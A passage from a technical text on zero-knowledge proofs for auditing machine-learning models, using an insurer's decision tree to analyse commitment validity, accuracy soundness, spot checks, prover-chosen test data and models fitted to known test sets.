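$$a_l = a_p, \qquad b_r = b_p$$

$$b_{l,j} = a_{r,j} \ \text{ if } p \text{ splits on feature } j, \qquad b_{l,j} = b_{p,j} \ \text{ and } \ a_{r,j} = a_{p,j} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

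In words, the left child's range ends where the right child's range begins, and nothing else changes from parent to child.

These equations alone aren't enough. Suppose a node covers amounts from 0 to 50 and splits at 80. The left child's range then runs from 0 to 80 and the right child's from 80 to 50, which satisfies the equations. The right box is empty, but the left box is larger than its parent and overlaps the neighbouring leaf that starts at 50. Campanelli and colleagues therefore require every box to be non-empty, with each lower bound strictly below its upper bound.

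They also require every node except the root to be the child of exactly one parent. A tree with $N$ nodes, $N_{\mathrm{int}}$ of them internal, has $2N_{\mathrm{int}} = N - 1$ places for children, one for each node except the root. If one node took two places, another would have no parent. No equation would then restrict that node's box, so it could be a copy of leaf B with the opposite label.

As written, the conditions still don't require an internal node to split on a feature. If it splits on none, the equations give both children the parent's entire box. The insurer could replace leaf B with such a node and put two leaves below it, one labelled "deny" and the other "approve". The resulting tree has seven nodes, every box is non-empty, every node except the root has one parent, and the $7,000 claim again has two provable answers. Campanelli and colleagues' conclusion that the boxes of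 different leaves never overlap holds only if every internal node splits on at least one feature. Proving this condition as well should add little computation, since it takes one extra range check per internal node.

With this addition the conclusion is correct. Boxes get strictly smaller from parent to child, so a chain of parents can't loop and must end at the root. The paths from the root to any two leaves separate at some node, where one path enters the left child's box and the other the right child's. These two boxes lie on opposite sides of the threshold for the feature that the node splits on, so no claim can be in both.

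The conditions allow slightly more than ordinary trees. A single question may test several features at once, sending a claim left if all of them are below their thresholds and right if none is. A claim with mixed results gets no answer. Campanelli and colleagues accept these "quasi-complete" trees because they are easier to check than ordinary ones, and a missing answer is much less dangerous than two answers for the same claim. The accuracy proof requires an answer for every test claim, so the insurer can't skip difficult ones. The tree could still give no answer for other claims, but a customer with such a claim would notice that the insurer couldn't provide a prediction proof.

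### Extractable commitments and their cost

The owner attaches the proof of these conditions, $\pi_{\mathrm{com}}$, to the commitment. This makes the commitment extractable: whenever an efficient adversary produces a string and a proof that pass the check, an extractor $E$ with access to the adversary's program can write out the tree inside. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of valid trees. The requirement is

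$$\Pr\left[\begin{array}{l}\mathrm{VerCom}(\mathrm{com},\pi_{\mathrm{com}})=1 \text{ and } E \text{ fails to output} \\ T\in\mathcal{T},\ \rho \ \text{ with } \ \mathrm{com}=\mathrm{Commit}(T;\rho)\end{array}\right]\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\mathrm{VerCom}$ is the public check of the proof. The adversary can produce the string in any way, whereas in the prediction game the string always came from running $\mathrm{Commit}$ on a model. Binding now applies to a tree, which gives each claim at most one answer, so the insurer can no longer choose between rows.

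The owner makes this proof once per model, and all later accuracy and prediction proofs depend on it. Everyone who relies on the commitment has to check the proof or trust an auditor who has checked it.

The record of which node is the child of which is a pair of tables with a column for every node, so in a straightforward version the number of equations would grow as $dN^2$. But each row of these tables contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so Campanelli and colleagues commit only to the positions of the ones. This reduces the proving time to the order of $dN\log(dN)$. For a tree with 1,001 nodes and 10 features, $dN^2$ is about 10 million and $dN\log(dN)$ is about 130,000, before constant factors. The proof consists of 16 smaller proofs, and its total size doesn't depend on the size of the tree.

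This work makes later proofs faster and smaller. Campanelli and colleagues estimate that proving accuracy takes a few seconds and checking the proof about a tenth of a second. For the 2020 scheme by Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues, they estimate two to five minutes for proving and around ten seconds for checking. They describe proving as almost ten times faster in one place and a hundred times faster in another. Judging by their own running times, the speedup is probably somewhere in between. The new proofs are at most about 3.8 kilobytes, compared with hundreds of kilobytes for the older ones.

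The older scheme has advantages too. It commits faster, because it only computes hashes, and it probably resists quantum computers. It also needs no trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters from secret numbers and must then delete those numbers. Campanelli and colleagues' scheme needs one, although the same setup can serve many models. Their proof of extractability also relies on the algebraic group model, an idealisation in which attackers can create new elements of the mathematical group used for the commitments only by combining elements they have already received.

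### Honest and malicious commitments

Campanelli and colleagues say that the security model of the 2020 scheme assumes an honestly generated commitment. Luck and colleagues say that both parties in the same scheme can be malicious. The two descriptions refer to different steps, so they do not conflict.

In Luck and colleagues' summary of the 2020 soundness definition, a cheating prover tries to output a commitment to a tree $T$ and a proof of an accuracy figure that $T$ doesn't have. The prover can choose a terrible tree and forge the proof. But the definition compares the claimed figure with the accuracy of $T$, so it assumes that the prover has properly committed to some tree, and it doesn't cover malformed commitments. Campanelli and colleagues describe the definition similarly, with the adversary choosing the tree and an honest procedure turning it into a commitment.

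According to Luck and colleagues, Confidential-PROFITT, a system for proving that decision trees are fair, also allows for a malicious model owner but assumes that this owner commits to its training data honestly.

It is reasonable to assume that a commitment is honest when one party produces the model and another runs it. A hospital might train a decision tree, publish a commitment to it, and pay a cloud company to answer queries. Patients who trust the hospital but not the cloud company need protection only against false proofs. If an insurer trains, commits to and runs its own model, its customers also need protection against a commitment that does not contain a valid model.

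The double-label example works against the table of boxes but doesn't carry over directly to the 2020 scheme, which uses a Merkle tree. Each node's hash covers its content and the hashes of its two children, and the root's hash serves as the commitment. A prediction proof reveals nothing about the claim's path through the tree, but shows that the path runs from the root to a leaf and matches the claim's result on each test. Each test can send the claim only one way, so as long as the format distinguishes tests from leaves, two different answers for one claim would require two different contents with the same hash, which binding rules out.

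The 2020 prediction scheme still falls short of the stronger definition. Each of its proofs covers a single path, so an extractor can recover that path but not the whole tree. A dishonest owner could put a random string where the hash of a subtree should be. The owner would then be unable to prove a prediction for any input that led there, but proofs for all other inputs would work normally.

The 2020 accuracy scheme does better because it checks the consistency of the entire tree. Zhang and colleagues included this check to save time, but it also means an extractor could recover every node. Campanelli and colleagues believe the scheme could be proved secure in their own, stronger security model, but they do not prove it. They also think their approach could make the scheme faster by moving the tree check into a separate proof that the owner makes only once.

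The Merkle commitment also accepts some graphs that aren't trees, in which two branches lead into the same node. Campanelli and colleagues think this is harmless and arguably a useful feature. This is plausible because a claim still follows one path from the root to one label, and merging two identical branches only saves space. The box table, however, needs its one-parent condition because its prediction proofs skip the path, and only this condition connects a leaf to the root.

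### Proofs of training

A proof of correct training also rules out malformed trees, since a tree-training algorithm only produces trees. *Sparrow*, by Pappas and Papadopoulos, lets an owner commit to a data set and a forest (a collection of decision trees) and prove that the forest is the correct result of training on that data. The proof runs a certification algorithm that checks the finished forest against the data, which is faster than repeating the training. For predictions, the system uses earlier techniques from Zhang and colleagues and from Campanelli and colleagues.

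*ZKBoost* (2026) defines soundness similarly for XGBoost, a widely used method for training boosted trees. An owner whose proof passes must know a data set and a valid model that the training algorithm derives from it. Such a model adds up the outputs of its trees, so if an owner used box tables without any check, a doubled leaf in just one table would let the owner choose between two totals.

Unlike a check of the finished tree, these proofs need access to the training data. For one tree and a 400-megabyte data set of about four million examples with 16 features each, Sparrow's prover needs 950 megabytes of memory, compared with 676 megabytes for running the certification algorithm without a proof. The owner still decides what goes into the data set, so correct training doesn't guarantee a good model.

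### Neural networks

The structure of a decision tree is part of what training produces, and the owner usually wants to keep it secret. Neural network developers, by contrast, normally fix the architecture beforehand and train only the weights. In the system of Liang and colleagues, for example, the architecture is public and the commitment contains only the weights. Any list of numbers of the right length then defines a function, because the architecture determines what to multiply and add at each step. A correctly specified network gives one answer to each input whatever its weights, so the doubled leaf has no equivalent.

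Publishing the structure also helps with trees. Campanelli and colleagues note that if the owner revealed the tree's shape and hid only the thresholds and labels, the number of equations would grow as $dN$ instead of $dN^2$, even without their method for sparse tables. Conversely, a network owner who wanted to hide the architecture would need to prove that the secret layers fit together.

When the architecture is public, the only remaining question is whether the prover knows any weights for it. Knowledge soundness guarantees that they do if the extractor recovers all the weights, as Luck and colleagues report for zkCNN with a suitable commitment scheme. An accepted proof then establishes that the commitment contains a valid model, which a separate check establishes for trees.

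A network can still have weights outside the range its designers intended. Because the proof's arithmetic is modulo a prime, every remainder is a possible weight. Modulo 97, for example, a weight of 49 acts like one half on even inputs, since $49 \times 4$ leaves a remainder of 2, but $49 \times 5$ leaves 51 rather than 2.5. A network with this weight always gives the same answer for the same input, but it doesn't correspond to any ordinary network with a weight of one half. A range check on the weights excludes such cases. Many systems look up intermediate results in a table of limited size for functions such as the exponential. In these systems, oversized values may also leave an input with no provable answer, as a gap in a quasi-complete tree can.

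Some parts of a language model are tables, such as the vocabulary, which assigns a number to each word or piece of a word. If the owner committed to a secret vocabulary without a check, they could list one word twice with different numbers and choose between two readings of the same claim. Making the vocabulary public prevents this. If it has to stay secret, the owner needs to prove that no word or piece is listed twice.

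Neither kind of check measures the model's quality. A tree with a single leaf labelled "deny" is valid, and so is a network whose weights are all zero. Campanelli and colleagues acknowledge that an owner can always commit to a useless tree and that their scheme can't prevent it. If the commitment contains a valid model, however, each test claim has at most one provable answer, so the owner can no longer choose the model's score after seeing the test set.

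## Soundness for an accuracy figure on a fixed test set

A valid model has exactly one score on any given list of labelled claims, and an accuracy proof should let the insurer prove only that score. Zhang, Fang and colleagues stated this requirement as a game in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020). As Luck and colleagues summarise it, a cheating prover wins if the verifier accepts a figure other than the committed tree's accuracy on the given data set.

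### The accuracy game

The formal version resembles the prediction game, with a test set $S$ in place of the single input and an accuracy figure $a$ in place of the answer:

$$\Pr\left[\begin{array}{l} V(\mathrm{pp},\mathrm{com},S,a,\pi)=1 \\ \text{and } \mathrm{acc}_S(h)\neq a \end{array} \;:\; \begin{array}{l} \mathrm{pp}\leftarrow \mathrm{Setup}(1^\lambda) \\ (h,\rho,S,a,\pi)\leftarrow A(\mathrm{pp}) \\ \mathrm{com}=\mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho)\end{array}\right]\le \varepsilon$$

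A proof system that meets this condition has fixed-set soundness. Like the prediction game, it covers only commitments that contain a valid model.

The adversary chooses $S$, including the labels, so the guarantee holds for every list the two sides might use. But the game therefore puts no restriction on the list. If the insurer picks 1,000 easy claims and proves its real score on them, it hasn't won the game, because the statement it proved is true.

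In this version the figure has to be exact. If the model gets 948 of 1,000 claims right, an accuracy figure of 94% or 95% is false. Most auditors only need to know whether the model clears a threshold $t$, and for them the second line of the winning condition becomes $\mathrm{acc}_S(h) < t$. The insurer then reveals less about its model, and it can truthfully prove a threshold lower than the highest one its model meets.

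Knowledge soundness and binding imply fixed-set soundness by the same argument as for predictions, except that the extracted and committed models now differ in their scores rather than in a single prediction. The bound is again $\kappa + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{bind}}$.

### From predictions to a score

An accuracy proof covers the model's prediction on each test claim and the number of correct predictions. For each test claim $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the prover shows that the committed model gives an answer $\hat y_i$. The prover then sets a match bit $b_i$, which is 1 if the answer equals the label and 0 otherwise, and shows that the bits add up to $a \cdot n$, where $a$ is the claimed accuracy and $n$ is the number of test claims. The answers and the bits can stay secret.

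The prover must not be able to set a bit to 1 for a wrong answer. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the equation $b_i = 1 - (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$ is enough. With more labels, a common method uses the difference $d_i = \hat y_i - y_i$ and a helper value $v_i$ that the prover supplies:

$$b_i = 1 - d_i v_i, \qquad d_i b_i = 0$$

If the answer is correct, $d_i$ is zero and the first equation gives $b_i = 1$. If it is wrong, $d_i$ isn't zero, so the second equation forces $b_i = 0$. Suppose the label is 7 and the model answers 4, with arithmetic modulo 97 as in the earlier toy example. Then $d_i = -3$, so the only valid bit is 0. The helper value that satisfies the first equation is 32, because $-3 \times 32 = -96$, which equals 1 modulo 97.

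The modulus has to be larger than the number of test examples. Modulo 97, 950 and 77 leave the same remainder, so a model with 77 correct answers out of 1,000 could pass for one with 950. This can't happen with primes of around $2^{255}$.

All the predictions must also refer to the same commitment. Otherwise the insurer could commit to one model that approves every claim and another that denies every claim, choose between them for each test claim, and score 100% with two useless models. Each test claim must count exactly once, or the insurer could leave out claims the model gets wrong and count one it gets right several times.

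Zhang and colleagues save work by checking the predictions for many inputs together. The prover then shows what share of the predictions match the labels. The result means the same as checking each prediction separately and counting the matches, as long as the combined check enforces all the same conditions.

### Accuracy proofs without a definition

Liu and colleagues present the accuracy proof in zkCNN as a generalisation of their prediction proof. According to Luck and colleagues, zkCNN defines soundness for predictions but not for accuracy. The same is true of ezDPS, Wang and Hoang's system for proving that a model's accuracy is above a threshold. Its definitions cover a malicious server that makes predictions for a client, and a client that follows the protocol but tries to learn the model's parameters.

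Suppose the prover publishes every answer with its own proof, all for the same commitment. The verifier can then count the correct answers, so a false accuracy figure requires at least one false answer, which soundness for predictions makes very unlikely.

This argument doesn't work if the proof hides the individual answers, because prediction soundness is about a published answer and here the prover publishes only the total. The combined proof needs knowledge soundness of its own, so that an extractor can recover the model and the model's score can be compared with the claim. zkCNN has knowledge soundness for predictions with a suitable commitment scheme, and extending this to many inputs is probably routine. The exact protocol would still need its own proof of knowledge soundness, especially if it processes the inputs together.

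A definition would also specify what the statement contains, including whether the labels are public, whether the figure is exact and who may choose the test set. Two systems could differ on all of these even if their arithmetic were equally sound.

### Bundles of prediction proofs

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply the idea to many kinds of model. Their toolkit, ezkl, converts a model from a standard file format into equations and makes one proof for each item in a test set. Each proof includes the input, the output and a hash of the model's weights. South and colleagues call the resulting package a verifiable evaluation attestation.

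Such a package certifies that the prover has weights that match this hash and produce these outputs on these inputs in this architecture. In the simplest version, the package is a bundle of files, and the reader computes the accuracy by comparing the outputs with the labels. The reader should also confirm that every proof has the same hash and that no test item is missing or repeated. If the owner drops the items that the model got wrong, the remaining proofs are still valid.

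An additional proof can do these checks and publish only the accuracy. This hides the individual outputs, which a competitor might use to train a copy of the model. South and colleagues point out that someone then has to audit the code that calculates the accuracy. Readers also can no longer examine the outputs for other problems. For instance, individual face recognition results could show that a model with a good overall score does much worse on women or people with darker skin.

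For language models, the scoring can be harder to prove than the predictions. A multiple-choice question with a one-token answer needs one proof and one comparison. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, requires the model to write code one token at a time, and the score depends on the result of running that code. To prove the score without revealing the code, the owner has to prove every token, show that each step started from the tokens the model had already produced, and prove the execution of the finished program. If the steps weren't linked, the owner could supply the beginning of a correct solution at every step, and the model would get credit for continuing programs it could not have written by itself.

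In 2024, proving a one-token answer from a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, so proving 1,000 such answers one after another would have taken 32 days. Newer systems are far faster, but an auditor can still avoid most of the computation by checking only a sample of the answers.

### How errors add up

Suppose first that the insurer proves all $n$ predictions and the auditor counts the matches. The accuracy figure can be false only if at least one of the answers is false. If each proof has a soundness error of at most $\varepsilon$, then

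$$\Pr[\text{the auditor accepts a false figure}] \le n\varepsilon$$

The bound holds even if the errors are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Wang's figure for NanoZK is $3 \times 10^{-37}$ per claim, so the bound is $3 \times 10^{-34}$ for 1,000 claims and $3 \times 10^{-28}$ for a billion.

A spot check is much weaker. The insurer commits to its answers for all 1,000 claims, and only then does the auditor choose $m$ of them at random and ask for proofs. If a share $q$ of the answers is false, each choice lands on a true answer with probability $1-q$. The insurer escapes with probability of about

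$$(1-q)^m$$

plus at most $m\varepsilon$ for errors in the proofs, which is negligible. With 100 checks, false answers on 5% of the claims escape with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. False answers on 1% escape with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

These figures apply when the auditor can pick the same claim twice. If the auditor picks 100 different claims out of 1,000, the probabilities fall slightly, to about 0.45% and 35%.

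The insurer will lie only about claims that its model gets wrong, so each false answer in a test set of 1,000 adds 0.1 percentage points to the reported accuracy. To raise a score from 90% to 95%, it needs 50 false answers and will almost certainly be caught. To raise it from 94% to 95%, it needs ten and has about a one in three chance of escaping detection. If the model got 949 right and the pass mark is 950, a single false answer is enough, and the auditor will miss it nine times out of ten.

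A spot check therefore supports a lower figure than the one the insurer claims. If at least 3% of the answers were false, 100 checks would find one with a probability of more than 95%, so an insurer that claims 95% accuracy and passes has given good evidence for a measured accuracy of about 92%. Reducing the margin takes many more checks. To catch false answers on 1% of the 1,000 claims with a probability of 99%, the auditor has to check about 370 of them.

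An insurer that can keep starting over also raises its chance of passing, from 37% for a single audit to 75% for at least one of three. The auditor can prevent this by treating a failed check as a failed audit, provided that honest rounding errors don't cause failures.

The auditor also needs to choose the sample directly. In a non-interactive proof, the prover would derive the sample by hashing its commitments, and it could privately try new randomness until the sample missed all the false answers. With an escape probability of 0.6%, this takes about 170 attempts on average. The same strategy is infeasible against an error of $3 \times 10^{-34}$.

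### Test data chosen by the prover

Everything so far takes the test set as given. Suppose instead that the insurer keeps it private and proves only that its model scores 100% on some list of 1,000 claims. Such a list exists for every model $h$, because the insurer can take any claims and label them with the model's own answers:

$$S_h = \{(x_1, h(x_1)), \ldots, (x_n, h(x_n))\}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{S_h}(h) = 1$$

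A model that denies everything scores 100% on a test set where every label is "deny". Every model scores 100% on some test set, so even a perfectly sound proof that such a set exists does not rule out any model. South and colleagues call results on private benchmarks "information-free in a vacuum".

Requiring correct labels doesn't solve the problem. If a model is right on only 30% of claims, the insurer can run it on about 3,300 correctly labelled claims and keep the roughly 1,000 that the model gets right. The score is again 100%, and an inspection of the labels would find no errors.

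If the insurer controls only part of the test set, it gains less. Say its model has an accuracy of $a_0$ on the independent part, and the insurer fills a share $s$ of the list with claims that the model gets right. The measured accuracy is then

$$a = (1-s)\,a_0 + s$$

With $a_0 = 90\%$, the insurer needs to control half of the list to reach 95%. With $a_0 = 60\%$, it needs 87.5%.

#### P2NIA

In P2NIA, an audit scheme by Bourrée and colleagues, the model's owner supplies the audit data by design. The scheme measures group fairness, such as whether a model approves men and women at similar rates. The owner uses some of its training data to generate artificial records and sends them to the auditor with the model's decisions, which the auditor compares across groups. This protects the training data and the model, and the auditor doesn't have to supply private data.

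Luck and colleagues report that P2NIA has no formal security model and assumes that the auditor doesn't know the distribution of the owner's training data. P2NIA also includes no proof that the decisions came from the model, so the owner can make up decisions that look fair.

Prediction proofs would prevent invented decisions, but the owner could still select the records. Suppose a model approves 90% of men's claims and 30% of women's. The owner sends the auditor 100 approved claims from each group, so the gap between the approval rates in the sample is zero. An owner could pass the audit this way unless the model gives the two groups no decision in common, for example by approving every man and denying every woman. An auditor who doesn't know what the data should look like can't tell that the sample is unusual.

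Luck and colleagues ask whether an owner who influences the audit data has a simpler option than building a model around those data. Selecting the records is simpler because the owner doesn't have to change the model.

#### Confidential-PROFITT

Confidential-PROFITT, the fairness system for decision trees, also uses the training data as the test data. The owner commits to both the tree and the data, then proves that the training records' paths through the tree meet certain fairness bounds. The bounds concern either demographic parity, which compares the groups' approval rates, or equalised odds, which compares the groups' approval rates among people with the same correct decision.

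An accepted proof shows that the tree is fair on a private data set that the owner chose. If the owner supplies the data honestly, as Confidential-PROFITT assumes, the proof shows that the tree has the properties a fairness-enforcing training algorithm would give it on real records. Without that assumption, the owner can select or invent the records, as in P2NIA. The proof also checks fairness at the tree's intermediate questions, which makes a suitable data set harder to construct, but the owner can keep adjusting the records until every check passes.

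Luck and colleagues think data sampled by the auditor could replace the training data here. They note that someone would first have to work out whether fairness at the intermediate questions carries over from a sample to the population. Accuracy proofs are easier to repair because the test set is already a separate input.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

An accuracy figure is informative only if someone other than the insurer, such as the auditor or the compilers of a public benchmark, chooses the test set or can at least inspect it. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) uses data from independent testers. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system in which an authority signs training data sets, and the same method could authenticate test data.

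| Test set | Who chooses the claims and labels | Can the insurer read the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Private, with a published hash | Whoever made the hash, often the insurer | Yes, if it made the set |
| Public benchmark | Its compilers, and anyone can inspect the result | Yes, before the audit |
| Supplied by the auditor | The auditor | Yes, once the auditor sends them |
| pvCNN | Many testers | No, they are encrypted |
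| Signed by an authority, as in ZKPROV | The authority | Yes |

#### A published hash

A hash fixes the contents of a test set but gives no information about their quality. South and colleagues suggest that a company could use a private benchmark to show that its models improve over time. The hash would prove that two models were tested on the same questions. But if the company picks the questions after training both models, it can choose ones that the new model gets right and the old one gets wrong.

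South and colleagues also suggest publishing proofs of facts about the hidden data. For example, the insurer could prove that half of the labels are "approve", so that a model that denies everything could score no more than 50%. Such proofs exclude some useless models, but they don't prevent the insurer from labelling the data with the model's own answers. A model that approves even policy numbers and denies odd ones could still score 100% on a balanced list labelled this way.

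The hash is more useful if a regulator creates the hidden benchmark, as South and colleagues also propose. It then shows that all companies' models were tested on the same benchmark, and the verifier trusts the regulator to have made that benchmark fair. Anyone can check the questions and labels in a public benchmark, but the insurer can study them before it builds its model.

#### Data from the auditor

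If the auditor supplies the test set, the verifier has to trust the auditor's choice of insurance claims and their labels. An auditor who doesn't have enough data might ask the insurer for past claims, which would let the insurer influence the test. The auditor can publish the test set so that others can judge it, unless it contains medical records or other private information.

Labels are a particular problem in insurance because the only record of the "correct" decision may be what the insurer decided at the time. A model that imitates an insurer's habit of denying valid claims would score very well against such labels. To avoid this, the auditor could have independent experts label the claims instead. Each label they get wrong changes the number of correct predictions by at most one, so if 2% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy is off by at most two percentage points.

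The insurer also has to trust the auditor, who could make a good model fail by mislabelling claims. Luck and colleagues describe a protocol by Kang and colleagues in which the model's owner commits to the model, the client commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the test set. If the owner can't prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the client pays for the service. Kang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, these payments discourage cheating. But a client who doesn't want to pay has a reason to choose an unfair test, so the two sides probably also need a way to dispute labels.

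#### Data from independent testers

In pvCNN, the developer never sees the test inputs. Weng and colleagues want to prevent developers from building a model around a known test set and to protect private test data. Testers encrypt the inputs, but not the labels, with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it.

The developer splits an image classifier into two parts and commits to both. It runs the first layers on the encrypted inputs and sends the encrypted results to a service provider. The service provider decrypts them, runs the remaining layers, compares the answers with the labels and reports the share that match. Each side proves that it did its part correctly, and one combined proof covers the data from all the testers. The split saves time because, according to Weng and colleagues, computing on encrypted data is roughly 10,000 to 100,000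 times slower than computing on unencrypted data.

Weng and colleagues don't trust the developer or the service provider, and they consider that the two might collude to fake proofs. But they assume that the testers' labels are correct and that the platform where everyone publishes their data is honest. The verifier therefore trusts a group of testers instead of a single auditor.

Using test data from outside testers is safer if the testers really are independent. But anyone can join as a tester, so a developer might sign up under several names. By the formula for partial control, a developer who supplies 10% of the test data can raise an accuracy of 60% to only 64%, but can raise 94.5% to just over 95%, which matters if the model has to reach 95%. The platform would have to check who the testers are or limit how much data each of them contributes.

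The secrecy of the inputs also depends on the assumption by Weng and colleagues that a well-chosen split or special training keeps the results of the first layers, which the service provider sees, from revealing the inputs. The developer is responsible for both the split and the training. A developer who colludes with the service provider could instead design first layers that preserve as much of the input as possible. The developer would then learn the test data too late to change the committed model, but in time to use it for the next one.

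#### Data signed by an authority

ZKPROV assumes that an authority, such as a hospital, is honest and that the company running the language model may not be. The authority arranges each data set in a hash tree and signs the root together with a description and an identifier. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it knows a valid signature, without revealing the data.

The link between the signed data and the model is less convincing. The company multiplies the changes in the model's weights by numbers derived from the signature and the description, and proves it did so correctly. Namazi and colleagues argue that this binds the model to its training data. But the company could do the same multiplication with any weights, so the equations alone don't show that the signed data influenced the model.

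Test data doesn't have this problem, because proving accuracy involves running the model on the data. The insurer would prove that the test claims belong to a set with a signed root and that its model labels 95% of them correctly. Customers could then rely on the figure without seeing anyone's medical history. They would still have to trust the authority to choose representative claims and label them correctly, since a signature only shows where the data came from.

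The statement would also have to name the data set. In ZKPROV, the company picks the signed data set that best fits a user's question. If an insurer could choose among 20 signed test sets in the same way, it would report its best result. With 1,000 random claims in each set and a true accuracy of 95%, the best of 20 independent scores exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points on average. ZKPROV already includes a data set identifier in what the authority signs, so the auditor can specify which test set to use before the insurer sees any scores.

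## Models chosen after the test data is known

An insurer that sees the test claims before committing to a model can choose one that is 95% accurate on them but poor on every other claim. The proof of accuracy is still valid, even if an independent auditor picks 1,000 representative claims and labels them all correctly. Luck and colleagues described this gap in July 2026. Unlike an owner who chooses the test data, the insurer here has no influence over which claims are tested.

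Model owners often know the test data early enough to choose a model that fits it. Anyone can download a public benchmark. According to Luck and colleagues, a company that audits another's model typically gives the owner the test set, and nothing ensures that the model was final by then. The same problem arises when an auditor reuses the insurance claims from last year's audit, because the insurer needed those claims to make last year's proof.

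Fixed-set soundness allows the owner to choose the model after seeing the test set $S$, because its definition doesn't specify when the model is chosen. But measured accuracy is a good estimate of true accuracy only if the model doesn't depend on $S$. An owner who knows $S$ can look for a model $h$ that does well on those particular examples, and for nearly every $S$ there is an $h$ with $\mathrm{acc}_S(h)=1$ and a low $\mathrm{acc}_D(h)$.

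### The known-test-data game

Luck and colleagues turn the gap into a game with three conditions, each of which is either true (1) or false (0). In the insurer example they are:

- $f(h,S)$, which the audit checks: the model labels at least 95% of the test set correctly.
- $F(h)$, which the auditor wants to know: the model's true accuracy is above 95%.
- $L(h)$, which serves the owner's own aim: the model denies more than 90% of all claims.

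The game has four steps.

1. The auditor draws the test set $S$ at random from the population $D$.
2. The owner sees $S$ and then chooses a model $h$, along with training data if the audit also covers training.
3. The auditor checks $f(h,S)$. The game assumes that this check never makes a mistake.
4. The owner wins if

$$f(h,S)=1,\qquad F(h)=0,\qquad L(h)=1$$

Since the check in step 3 is perfect, the owner can't win by forging a proof or breaking a commitment. Reducing the soundness error therefore doesn't change the owner's chance of winning this game.

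The condition $L$ makes it harder for the owner to win. Without it, the owner could win with a model that is merely bad, which would be of little use to a company that wants to save money. A win under $L$ shows that the owner can pass the audit and still get the behaviour it wants. But a good defence should work without $L$, because customers also need protection from an owner who is incompetent or has some other motive.

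In its general form, $F$ requires the model to have a probability greater than some $p$ of passing the same check on a fresh test set. For accuracy, the two versions of $F$ differ little when the test set is large. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would have a probability of less than $10^{-140}$ of scoring 95% on 1,000 fresh claims.

### A model that has stored the answers

Suppose 60% of all claims deserve denial. The insurer commits to a model that has stored the correct answers to the 1,000 test claims and denies every other claim. It scores 100% in the audit. In use, it denies nearly every claim, including nearly all of the 40% that are valid, so its true accuracy is about 60%. A model that was 95% accurate would wrongly deny at most 5% of claims.

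This model wins the game because it passes the audit, has a true accuracy below 95%, and denies more than 90% of claims. It can also be small, because it denies unknown claims by default and only has to recognise the roughly 400 test claims that should be approved.

The safeguards from the earlier sections work as intended here. The commitment contains a valid model that gives one answer per claim, and the accuracy proof is correct. The insurer doesn't need to swap the model after the audit, because the certified model already denies nearly every claim. Each denial comes with a valid prediction proof.

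The trick requires that new insurance claims rarely match test claims. If a claim consisted of ten yes-or-no answers, there would be 1,024 possible claims. If these were equally common, 1,000 random test claims would cover about 62% of them, and a model that stored the correct outputs for those test claims would be right on most new claims too. With 30 yes-or-no answers, there would be more than a billion possible claims, and the test set would cover less than a millionth of them. Real insurance claims include amounts, dates and descriptions, so exact repeats are rare.

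The auditor can't detect the stored answers by examining the proof more closely. Let $h_{\mathrm{good}}$ be a model with a true accuracy of 97% and $h_{\mathrm{mem}}$ the model with the stored answers, and suppose both pass a test that reveals only whether the score is at least 95%. By the definition of zero knowledge, a simulator that knows neither model can imitate what the auditor sees in either audit. Hence

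$$\mathrm{view}(h_{\mathrm{good}})\;\approx\;\mathrm{Sim}\;\approx\;\mathrm{view}(h_{\mathrm{mem}})$$

where $\approx$ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. An auditor who could read the model would probably become suspicious of a decision tree with a separate leaf for each approved test claim. The secrecy that protects the insurer's property removes this chance.

### Knowing part of the test set

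An owner may know only some of the test claims, perhaps because the auditor mixes old claims with new ones. Let $q$ be the share it knows and $a$ the model's true accuracy. The arithmetic is the same as for an owner who fills part of the test set with easy claims, so the expected measured accuracy is

$$q+(1-q)\,a$$

To reach 95% accuracy on average, the owner of a model with 60% accuracy therefore has to know 87.5% of the test set, and the owner of a model with 90% accuracy has to know half of it.

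These figures are averages, so an owner who knows 875 of the 1,000 test claims and has a model that is 60% accurate passes about half the time, depending on how many of the other 125 the model gets right. To have a 95% chance of passing, the owner would need to know about 895.

An auditor can use the formula in reverse. If the owner can have known at most a share $q$ of the test set, a measured accuracy of 95% still implies a minimum true accuracy, apart from sampling error:

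| Share of the test set known to the owner | Lowest true accuracy consistent with a score of 95% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 94.4% |
| 25% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 87.5% | 60% |
| 95% | 0% |

A small leak does little damage, but once the owner knows most of the test set, the score means very little. Luck and colleagues write that their attacks work even if the owner knows only a small fraction of the audit data. For accuracy, this can only be true when the gap to be closed is small. Knowing 10% of the test set raises a 60% model's score by four percentage points on average, so the model still fails by a wide margin. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of knowing test data, because a single setting controls both how much of the test set the owner exploits and how far its training data depart from honest data.

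An owner who knows the test set can also inflate the score without storing any answers, by building many models and committing to the one that scores best. Developers routinely do this when they compare models on a public benchmark, often without intending to deceive. A model with a true accuracy of 94% has about a one in ten chance of scoring at least 95% on 1,000 claims. If the models' errors were independent, the owner would need to try about ten such models to reach that score, or more than a hundred million if their true accuracy were 90%. Picking the best of several models therefore inflates the score by a point or two, whereas storing answers can inflate it by any amount.

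### What is proved and what is measured

For decision trees, Luck and colleagues have a mathematical proof. It concerns a tree $T$ that a standard algorithm grows until every leaf contains training examples of only one label. They show that an owner who knows the test set can choose the training data so that

$$T(x)=\text{approve}\ \implies\ \|x-r\|_\infty<\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } r\in S$$

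In words, the tree approves a claim only if it differs from some test claim by less than $\varepsilon$ in every feature. It also labels every test claim correctly, which of course requires that no two test claims have identical features but different labels. Since the tree denies everything far from the test set, its true accuracy is limited:

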